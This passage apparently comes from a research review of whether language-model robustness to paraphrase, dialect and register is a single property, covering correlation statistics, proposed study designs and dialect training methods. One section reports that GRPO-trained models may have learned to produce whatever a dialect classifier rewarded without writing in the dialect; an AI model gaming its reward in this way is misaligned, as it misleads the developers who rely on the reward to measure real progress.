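These figures are much too uncertain to rule out that robustness is a single property. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant, and the observed 0.29 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.5 to 0.8. Removing GPT-5 alone raises the correlation between word-level changes and padding from 0.29 to 0.68. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it may rank differently in normal use. Three of the other models are from the Qwen family and three are from the Llama family. Related models probably share some weaknesses, so the effective sample is even smaller.

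The paraphrase column is the least reliable because seven of the eight models had similar results, ranging from a gain of 0.01 points to a loss of 1.18, so small chance differences could reorder most of them. Both negative correlations involve paraphrase, while the three correlations among word-level changes, padding and added text average 0.22. None of the four kinds of change involves dialect, which is one of the variations that matter most to users.

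### How noise hides agreement

Unreliable tests cannot agree closely, even if they measure the same thing. Psychologists estimate the underlying correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

If two robustness tests have a correlation of 0.3 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and a developer would be wrong to conclude that the tests measure mostly different things. If both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.33. The correction requires accurate estimates of reliability, but Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so nobody can estimate how reliable their score drops are.

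A reliability as low as 0.5 is quite plausible for a drop, even on a test with very reliable scores. A drop is a difference between two scores. When the scores are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is:

$$R_{\text{drop}} = \frac{R_{\text{score}} - r}{1 - r}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the original and changed scores. Suppose both scores have a reliability of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.90 with each other. The drop then has a reliability of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences between models, because a strong model does well on both versions, while the chance errors remain. Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of 34 models in an earlier test, so this is a serious problem for drops caused by paraphrase.

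Noise in a model's original score can also create false agreement between the tests. All four drops are measured from that score, so if it is too high by chance, all four will be too large and the model will look consistently fragile. Researchers can avoid this by running the original questions several times and using a different run for each comparison.

### Whether models share weak points

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether robustness is a property of the model. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of factual multiple-choice questions and three sets of questions about politics and values. They changed the prompts in seven ways and always took the model's most probable answer. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions on which a model gave its most common answer,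 so six A's and two B's would score 0.75.

| Change | All questions | Factual | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.407 | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Labels of options | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Format | 0.808 | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrase | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.935 | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.933 |

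Kamal and colleagues then tested whether the differences between models depend on which type of change the researchers make. This interaction was far too large to be chance (χ² = 617, 18 degrees of freedom). They conclude that robustness "is not a single model trait".

Robustness may not be a single property, but an interaction between model and test does not establish that. Suppose one model has a consistency of 0.95 under paraphrase and 0.60 under reordered options, and another has 0.90 and 0.30. The gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.30, which is an interaction, but the first model is more robust on both tests. The fall from 0.913 to 0.407 is a difference in average harm, which is also compatible with a single property. Rejecting a single property would require showing that the models' ranking changes between tests, and four model families are too few to measure how often that happens.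 Qwen was generally the most stable under reordering.

The figure of 0.407 needs checking. Kamal and colleagues say that they standardised answers by translating substituted labels back to the original options, but they do not mention doing the same for reordered options. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same answer after it moved from B to C would count as inconsistent. A consistency of 0.485 on factual questions seems low for models that answer many of them correctly.

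However, option order does affect answers. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The answers were acceptably stable when they reworded the statements slightly or changed the final punctuation, but much less stable when they reversed the answer scale. A model that tends to pick the option in a certain position can be unaffected by paraphrase and still change its answers when the scale is reversed, which is a good reason to expect sensitivity to paraphrase and sensitivity to option order to be separate.

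Different families can also have different weak points. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models from four families. They tested every combination of five versions each of the instruction, the questions, the answer symbols and the description of the person the model should imitate. Qwen models were particularly sensitive to changes in the instruction, and Llama models to changes in the answer symbols. The researchers found no unified pattern of robustness, even within a family. Part of this may come from their use of a form of likelihood scoring.

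They also found that a model can look robust because it ignores part of the prompt. Some changes hardly affected Llama-3.2-1B's answers, but the imagined person hardly affected them either. A ranking based only on how little the answers change would put such a model near the top.

### Where each model breaks

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests how much change a model can tolerate before it fails, which consistency does not measure. It applies seven types of change to 100 school maths problems, with up to five levels of severity for each type. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80 per cent of its accuracy on the original problems. Using each model's own baseline partly accounts for differences in ability.

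| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Misspellings and other noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Padding with background detail | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Phi-4-mini's performance collapsed when problems contained misspellings but held up when they contained irrelevant sentences and padding, while GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. The seventh type of change made problems unanswerable, so it tested whether models noticed this rather than whether they kept the same answer.

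The size of the reversal is clearer from Golsefid's stability score, which is accuracy with the most heavily altered problems counting more.

| Model | Original problems (per cent) | Misspellings (per cent) | Irrelevant sentences (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 85.3 | 68.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 47.2 | 72.9 |

These gaps are hard to explain by chance, because there were more than 600 altered problems of each type. General ability cannot explain them either, because the weaker model handled irrelevant sentences better. This is the clearest case of two models with opposite weaknesses.

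This evidence still comes from only one pair of models. Both o4-mini and Gemini withstood every change except conflicting instructions, which a single robustness property would also predict. No model collapsed under paraphrase, the change closest to ordinary variation in how people write, so the collapse points do not show which of these models handles paraphrase best.

The choice of measure can also change which models look robust. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered text given to four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen models, then measured how much harder the text became to predict and how much the models' continuations changed. Typing errors in 30 per cent of characters made the text harder to predict for both families. This effect was smaller for GPT-2, but its continuations changed slightly more. When the researchers shuffled words instead, GPT-2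 did worse on both measures. They conclude that their results do not support a uniform ranking of the two families.

These models are tiny by current standards and are not assistants. Most of the changes also damage the meaning, since shuffling a third of a text or replacing words at random would confuse people too. The two families split text differently, so their predictability scores are not fully comparable. The study is useful mainly as a warning that two tests of the same models on the same altered text can disagree because of how researchers score them.

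### One model on several tasks

If robustness is a single property, it should also carry over from one task to another. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made up to 17 kinds of change to about 100 examples each, across six tasks. GPT-4o wrote the changes and people checked them. The score is the percentage of examples on which a model's result changed, counting gains as well as losses, so lower is better. The table shows the averages for four of the tasks: finding names of people and places, working out whom a pronoun refers to, solving maths problems and following instructions.

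| Model | Names | Pronouns | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

Llama was the most robust of these models at finding names and the least robust at maths. DeepSeek was the least robust at finding names but the second most robust at maths. Across the six pairs of tasks, the rank correlations calculated from these averages range from −0.8 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.12. Five models are too few to show that any of these correlations is real, and on maths GPT-5 and DeepSeek differ by less than one problem in 100. The averages also include negation, which often changes the right answer, so a model that missed the change in meaning would count as fragile.

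A change to a sentence seems to do most harm when it disturbs a clue that the task depends on. Switching a sentence from active to passive altered 26.2 per cent of results on pronouns but 2.6 per cent on maths. Changing capital letters altered 11.5 per cent of results on names but 2.2 per cent on maths. The order in which people appear in a sentence helps to interpret a pronoun, and capitals help to identify a name, but neither matters much in a sum. If this explanation is right, a model's robustness depends partly on which clues it uses for each task, and a single score covering all tasks would hide large differences between them.

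**The dialect and casual-style tests agreed somewhat better.** Otmakhova and colleagues tested both casual English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The rank correlation between the five models' results on the two, calculated from the published scores, is 0.45 for pronouns, 0.22 for maths and 0.41 for instructions. GPT-5 was the least affected by Singlish on all three tasks. This comparison excludes the scores for names because four of the eight models in that table have identical figures for style and for changes in length, which looks like a copying error.

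All three correlations are in the direction expected if robustness is a single property, and they cover the kinds of variation most relevant to this report. But they all come from the same five models, and Singlish rewrites are usually casual as well. The agreement may therefore reflect sensitivity to informality rather than to dialect itself.

Results for newer models working as agents agree even less between tasks. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. It removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors in the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the descriptions of the agent's tools. The correlation between the models' percentage losses on the two benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, is 0.05. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking,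 consulting and law, but came sixth on Toolathlon, which uses a wider range of software.

These changes go well beyond rewording, and the measurements are probably unreliable because each agent attempted each original task only once. GLM-5.2 solved 4 of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks and had the largest loss, 56 per cent. If it had solved one fewer, its loss would have been 41 per cent, about the same as Qwen3.8-Max's. The underlying correlation could easily be moderate even though the measured one is near zero.

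Xu and colleagues also found moderate correlations between different kinds of change after removing each model's overall level from the figures. Because of that adjustment, the correlations show that some tasks are fragile under several kinds of change, but they are not evidence that some models are, or that robustness is a single property.

### The case for a common property

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that different perturbations are largely equivalent, like different ways of adding noise to a task. They found few outliers among the perturbations they tried, and they cite ToRR, the benchmark of questions about tables, on which no type of perturbation was consistently the hardest. If they are right, a model needs only a general resistance to noise, and one test would be enough to measure it.

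The average harm from two changes does not show whether they are interchangeable or separate, because it does not show which models were hurt. Two changes could each lower scores by 3 points on average while hurting different models. A better test would check whether two independent sets of paraphrases hurt the same models, and then whether a set of typing errors hurts those models too. If the changes are interchangeable, the overlap between paraphrases and typing errors should be as close as the overlap between the two sets of paraphrases. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also did not include dialect or register, which can introduce words and grammar that a model has not learned. General resistance to noise seems unlikely to help with an unknown word.

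The link between ability and consistency is stronger evidence that different tests agree. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, accuracy and consistency correlated at 0.79 among the larger models but at −0.51 among the smaller ones. If more capable models are generally more robust, different tests should agree to some extent as a side effect of ability, and a buyer could do reasonably well by choosing the most capable model.

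In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4 per cent on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6 per cent, although the two are only one point apart on an index of general capability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, in a sample of ten small models (1 to 7.6 billion parameters), larger models did not have a smaller gap between their best and worst prompts.

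*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) suggests that performance and robustness have shared causes. Across 12,000 instructions with 11 variants each, instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied less between variants. Average score accounted for 70 per cent of the differences in how much scores varied (*R*² = 0.70). But an instruction that averages 99 out of 100 has almost no room to vary, so a strong link would appear even without shared causes. The figure also compares instructions, so it cannot show whether a model that handles one kind of change well handles others.

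A reasonable guess is that models have some general robustness, mostly tied to ability, and particular weak points that matter at least as much. Psychologists often find a similar pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests are related but far from identical. The evidence for particular weak points is currently somewhat better than the evidence for general robustness, because of reversals like the one between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini. But hardly any of these studies measured how reliable their robustness scores were, so the role of general robustness could be considerably larger than it looks.

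### A study that could settle it

No published study seems to have compared robustness to dialect, register and paraphrase across enough models to show whether the tests agree on which models are robust. Studies of other subjects show how to make such a comparison. In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks by checking whether benchmarks assigned to the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks assigned to different concepts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses such a matrix to compare two personality questionnaires.

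For style tests, the traits would be robustness to dialect, register and paraphrase. The methods would be different tasks and different sources of rewording, such as native speakers, rules and language models. After researchers controlled for the models' ability, each explanation would predict a different pattern of correlations.

| Tests being compared | One property | Separate sensitivities | Effect of the method only |
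|---|---|---|---|
| Same variation, different methods | High | High | Low |
| Different variations, different methods | High | Low | Low |
| Different variations, same method | High | Low | High |

Comparing different kinds of variation, measured by different methods, is the most informative. Suppose GPT-4o writes both the dialect and the casual versions of a set of maths problems. The same models might rank highly on both because they cope well with GPT-4o's writing, or because they are good at maths. Neither explanation would account for the agreement if robustness to dialect in maths problems written by native speakers also predicted robustness to text messages about booking a flight.

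The number of models matters most. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 models, while 0.6 takes about 20. Suppose a study used three tests each for dialect, register and paraphrase, with 500 items per test, two versions of each item and five runs of each version. With 85 models, it would need about 3.8 million answers. The test of 34 models on reworded benchmarks needed more than 10 million. Paying people to write and check the dialect items would probably be harder than collecting the answers.

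Repeated runs would let the researchers estimate each test's reliability and correct the correlations between tests for it. The researchers would also need a second set of rewordings for each test, because a model may be sensitive to one writer's phrasing. If a test's reliability were 0.5, using four times as many items would raise it to about 0.8, provided the new items were as good as the old ones. The researchers could allow for ability by comparing models with the same accuracy on the original items, measured in separate runs so that luck in one score did not affect the other.

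Researchers could then estimate how many factors the results support, for example with parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than factors found in random data of the same size. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) applies this method to 19 behavioural traits and finds three factors, which recur in all three models it covers. For style tests, one strong factor would suggest that robustness is a single property, while three factors matching dialect, register and paraphrase would suggest a separate sensitivity to each. One general factor with three smaller ones would suggest a mixture of general robustness and separate sensitivities.

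It is hard to choose which models to include in a factor analysis. Jung and colleagues left the analysis out because nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. A sample of 85 models might include 20 versions of Llama, whose shared weaknesses would look like a factor. The study of behavioural traits instead created 73 to 89 variants of each model by prompting or training it differently. This makes a large sample easy to get, but the variants differ only in ways the researchers chose, so a factor found among them may not separate the models people choose between in practice. For style tests, it would be safer to use a few models from each of many developers and check whether the factors remain when any one model family is left out.

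As a last step, the researchers could use each model's results on paraphrase and register to predict how much its performance would drop on a dialect that was not in the study, then check whether this prediction was better than one based on accuracy alone. If it was not, developers would still have to test each dialect separately.

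## Whether training on one kind of variation protects against another

Researchers can train a single model on one kind of variation and test it on others to see whether its weaknesses are related. If training on misspellings also improves the model's performance on Swiss German, the two weaknesses probably share some causes. If it doesn't, they may be separate.

A gain on the second variation can have causes other than transfer, though. The model may have improved because it read more German, and training a second copy on the same amount of unaltered text controls for this. It may also have become better at the task in general, which testing on standard German helps detect because those scores should rise too. Or the two variations may overlap on the surface, as when a random typing error produces a dialect spelling, which is harder to rule out. The absence of a gain is also ambiguous, because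 the training may have been too brief to change much.

Many experiments can't show whether training on one kind of variation protects against another, because they train and test on the same kind. For example, *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrased questions made Llama-3.1-8B more consistent across paraphrases. The mixed-style speech training of 1998 had the same limitation.

### Closely related changes

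Training transfers between similar kinds of variation. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares three kinds of character noise. A small programming model trained on one of them did best on all three, solving 16 to 18 per cent of problems under each.

*destroR* (2025) describes attacks on Bangla models in which a program searches for a rewording that keeps the meaning but changes the model's answer. Paraphrase attacks succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time against models trained on paraphrases and 14.1 per cent against models trained on every kind of attack. Training on the other kinds of attack seems to have added some protection against paraphrase, unless the models trained on every kind just had more training examples.

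MuRIL was the most robust model against all five attacks, which is what we would expect if robustness were a single property. But the study compares only a few models, and several of the attacks are similar because they work by swapping words.

### Altered German, Italian and Arabic

Dialect is a harder test because it can change spelling, words and grammar together. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued the training of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on web pages in German, Italian and Arabic. They trained one version on unaltered text and four others on text in which a program had altered about half the documents, using a different kind of alteration for each version. The table shows how each alteration changes the German for "Is it raining today", with dots where the model splits a word into pieces.

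| Text | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | Reg·net es heute |
| Different splits | Reg·net es he·ute |
| Random pieces | Reg·zu es heute |
| Random letters | Reg·net es hel·te |
| Sound changes | Reg·net ec hö·uta |
| South Tyrolean dialect (not used in training) | Reg·nt·s he·inte |

The random-letter program made at most one change per word, by adding, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. The sound-change program replaced sounds with similar ones, roughly the way sounds differ between related dialects.

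Llama-2 splits German and Italian words into more pieces when the text is in dialect or contains random letters. Standard German averaged 1.78 pieces per word, German dialects 1.88 and German with random letters 1.96. For Italian the figures were 1.82, 2.14 and 1.98. For Arabic they were all between 5.4 and 5.5, because Llama-2 already splits Arabic almost letter by letter.

The researchers then froze the models and trained simple classifiers on their internal activity, using only standard-language examples. The nine tests included finding names, judging sentiment and identifying what a user wants from a voice assistant. This table gives the average gain in points over the original model on dialect, calculated from the published scores.

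| Training text | German | Italian | Arabic | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Different splits | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Random pieces | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Random letters | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Sound changes | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Srivastava and Chiang emphasise that further training improved on the original model in 43 of 45 comparisons. But nine of the 45 involve training on unaltered text, which is a fairer baseline than the original model. Training on altered text beat that baseline in only 17 of 36 comparisons. About two-thirds of the gain from random letters would have come from extra training on unaltered text alone.

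**The remaining benefit is mostly in German.** Training on text with random letters beat training on unaltered text by 3.8 points in German and 0.7 in Italian, and made no difference in Arabic. The German dialects in these tests differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the Arabic ones also differ a lot in vocabulary and grammar. Training on misspelled text therefore seems to protect against unfamiliar spelling but not against other dialect differences.

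General improvement can't explain the German result, because the random-letter version got 4.0 points better at picking out details such as times from requests in German dialects, but 2.2 points worse in standard German.

The Arabic result is less certain. In a single run with another model, Qwen2-7B, training on text altered with random letters raised the Arabic dialect sentiment score from 62.2 to 67.9, while training on unaltered text lowered it to 61.2.

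### Evidence for different mechanisms

Srivastava and Chiang also argue that the alterations work in different ways. They measured how well each model predicted text and how similar its internal representations of a sentence and the dialect version were. In German, training with random letters raised this similarity from 0.783 to 0.902, where 1 is the maximum, while training on unaltered text raised it to 0.852.

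With random letters, dialects whose similarity rose more also gained more in score (correlation 0.81), while better text prediction was unrelated to the gains (0.01). With unaltered text, the gains correlated with better prediction (0.38) and had little relation to similarity.

This is suggestive, but the similarity correlations cover only 11 dialects, seven of them Arabic. Arabic similarity started at 0.989, so it could hardly rise. A difference between German and Arabic could therefore account for much of the 0.81 correlation. The correlations with prediction use 32 results each, so even the gap between 0.38 and 0.01 could be due to chance.

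An earlier experiment gives a clearer reason to think that spelling and vocabulary are separate problems. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) trained BERT, an older and much smaller model, on nine artificial varieties of English, one at a time. They used 264, 2,641 or 26,415 training sentences and tested whether the model could fill in a missing word.

A few examples of changed spellings, such as "poodz" for "boots", helped the model, but adding more soon stopped helping. The model needed far more data to handle new words and meanings, such as "buskin" for "boot", and then improved sharply. The different learning curves suggest separate weaknesses, although the changes also differed in severity.

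Training on consistent, dialect-like changes can prepare a translation system for dialects better than training on random changes. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained translation systems on artificial dialects, which they made by consistently changing the sounds, endings and grammatical words of a standard language. This raised BLEU by an average of 4.1 points for varieties that the system M2M translated poorly into English. Training on random changes to letters and words raised it by only 0.4 points, no more than training on unaltered text did.

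The task may explain why this result differs from the German one. A classifier can recognise a request to set an alarm from one familiar word, but a translation system has to interpret nearly every word. The random version also replaced some whole words with unrelated ones, which may have taught the system to mistranslate. Arabic again benefited little from the artificial dialects, gaining 1.0 point compared with 11.5 for the Romance languages.

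### Practice with real dialects

Training on one real dialect can help with another, as it seemed to for the Japanese speech models. *Dialect Matters* (Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) tested this with related language varieties in India, using recordings of people describing pictures.

A recogniser trained on 7.2 hours of Marwari had a word error rate (WER) of 30.1 per cent on Jaipuri, a dialect absent from its training data. Adding standard Rajasthani brought the training data to 16.8 hours, and the WER was 30.9 per cent. On Thethi, another dialect absent from the training data, training on 15.6 hours of dialect speech gave a WER of 35.3 per cent, while training on a 50.6-hour mixture of dialect speech and larger languages gave 41.2 per cent. The amount of data can't explain these results, since the smaller sets did as well or better.

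The most striking comparison is less trustworthy. On Haryanvi, one recogniser had a word error rate of 51.3 per cent after training on 1.7 hours of dialect speech, and another had a rate of 93.0 per cent after training on 101.7 hours that were mostly Hindi. But the second recogniser's character error rate was 145 per cent, which suggests that it was producing long stretches of nonsense. Across all the pairings the researchers tried, training on a dialect was only weakly associated with fewer errors on other dialects (a correlation of −0.20).

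Training can also fail to transfer between registers of the same dialect. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models on equal amounts of Québec French text and tested whether they could choose the meaning of regional expressions. Training on informal text, mostly from web forums, lowered eight models' scores on this test but raised all nine models' scores on standard French expressions.

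CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gained the most from training. Its score on Québec expressions rose from 27.5 to 35.7 after training on formal text, but only to 28.2 after training on informal text. Doubling the amount of a half-and-half mixture of the two added 0.1 points. Removing literature from the full training mixture lowered the score from 33.7 to 28.3, while removing Wikipedia made no difference.

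Khan and colleagues suggest that older literary works contain more of the traditional expressions in the test. If so, the gain comes from overlap in wording, and the model may be no better at understanding a text message from Montréal. The strongest models had little room to improve, and even with formal text, Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.4 points and Qwen2.5-14B lost 2.2.

### Small add-ons and mixtures

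The German and Québec experiments both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. A language model multiplies its internal activity by large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each one:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The original matrix *W* stays fixed, and training changes only *B* and *A*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and an add-on of rank 16, training changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can therefore keep one shared model and a separate add-on for each dialect.

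In *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, Alali and Issam trained add-ons that adapt a model to Arabic dialects. Merging add-ons made the model's output more faithful to the dialect for Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic. They also had the model produce several candidates and took dialect into account when choosing among them. These results don't show whether a merged add-on would help with a dialect absent from training, such as Tunisian.

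Another way to combine specialised components is a mixture of experts, in which a router sets how much each component is used for a given input. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Maheshwari and others (2026) that combined this design with LoRA to classify dialect text. An unfamiliar dialect is particularly difficult for a mixture because all the components available to the router were trained for something else.

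The German, Italian and Arabic experiment is better evidence about dialects left out of training, because its add-ons were not deliberately trained on any dialect. Its results support some transfer to unfamiliar spelling.

### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

Painter and colleagues tested whether models that practise reading dialects also learn to write in them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in three stages:

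1. The models read about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English.
2. They learned from example answers, either in standard English or converted by Multi-VALUE rules into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.
3. They practised preferring dialect answers. One method, DPO, used pairs of dialect and standard answers. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, rewarded the model's own answers for containing dialect features and keeping the meaning.

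African American English was not one of the target varieties, so scores on it can show whether the training transferred. The table gives scores before training and after the second stage with standard answers. GLUE is a set of standard English tests, and VALUE is its African American English counterpart.

| Model | GLUE, before | GLUE, after | VALUE, before | VALUE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
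| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between standard and dialect scores shrank for all three models, but only Qwen improved much on the dialect. Llama's gap shrank mainly because it got worse at standard English, and Gemma got worse at both. Qwen ended up scoring higher in dialect than in standard English, which suggests that the two sets of tests differ in more than dialect.

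Exposure to many varieties did not make the models write in them. Their answers in Indian English had almost no dialect features until the models were trained on converted examples. A program then found at least one feature in 37.7 per cent of answers meant to be in Indian English, 10.0 per cent of answers meant to be in Northern British English and 3.3 per cent of answers meant to be in Australian English. One answer began "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". The program misses some features by design, so the true rates are probably higher.

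Rewarding dialect features directly did not work well. GRPO earned the highest rewards, but for Llama and Qwen its answers had the fewest dialect features by a separate count. The reward came from a classifier trained on rule-generated dialect, so the models may have learned to produce whatever the classifier scored highly.

When Llama was trained on the converted examples, people judged its answers more dialectal than those of the version trained on standard answers in 84 per cent of cases for Indian English, 87 per cent for Northern British and 48 per cent for Australian, excluding ties.

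These ratings need checking. The published agreement between the two annotators for Indian English is 28 per cent. But the 84 per cent figure implies that they preferred the dialect version in about 36 of their 50 judgements, which would mean they agreed on at least 11 of the 25 pairs, or 44 per cent.

Training can improve a model's recognition of a dialect without this imitation problem. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their artificial conversations, and its accuracy at identifying varieties in real texts rose from 38.9 to 58.3 per cent. Many users may prefer fairly standard replies, as their annotators did, but Painter and colleagues argue that users should at least have the choice.

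### Changing the model or rewriting the input

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and convert the user's words into the standard variety. Bafna and colleagues compared this with training on artificial dialects. Their program used a dictionary to replace words with standard equivalents. The table shows average changes in BLEU for translation into English, again for varieties the systems translated poorly.

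| Method | M2M | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Training on artificial dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| Replacing grammatical words | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Replacing other words | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Training and replacing grammatical words | +6.1 | +4.1 |

Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, so they probably fix partly different problems. Training teaches a system to recognise altered forms of words it knows. Replacement helps with short grammatical words that may look nothing like their standard equivalents. For example, M2M copied one Sicilian phrase unchanged, but translated it after the program replaced "ntâ" with the Italian "nella" ("in the").

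Replacement had less consistent effects than training. It raised M2M's scores on Indic varieties by 12.0 points but its scores on Arabic varieties by only 0.8, partly because Arabic often attaches grammatical words to other words, and the program couldn't find them there. It made translation worse for languages that the systems already handled well, such as French and Spanish. In a sample from four languages, only 56.5 per cent of the dictionaries' translations of grammatical words were correct, although replacement still helped with some varieties.

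Rewriting needs no training and works with models that developers can't modify. Developers can also switch it off when it does harm. But they have to know which dialect the user is writing in, and any mistake in the rewriting carries over into the answer. Rewriting is most useful when there is little or no dialect data to train on, as was the case with conversion in the 2012 Arabic experiments.

Training doesn't require identifying the dialect each time, but it can damage other abilities. CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal Québec text. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 38 if that answer was right 60 per cent of the time, so CroissantLLM may have become biased towards "yes" or "no". Training on the half-and-half mixture of Québec text gave a score of 40.8, which rose to 50.1 when standard French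 replaced half of that data.

A language model can rewrite whole sentences more flexibly than a dictionary, but it may change too much. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) describes converting Greek dialects with 14 spelling rules followed by a language model. The model tended to replace words that were already standard, so the researchers instructed it to keep them. That instruction can also cause errors, because a word can exist in both varieties with different meanings, as "pants" does in British and American English.
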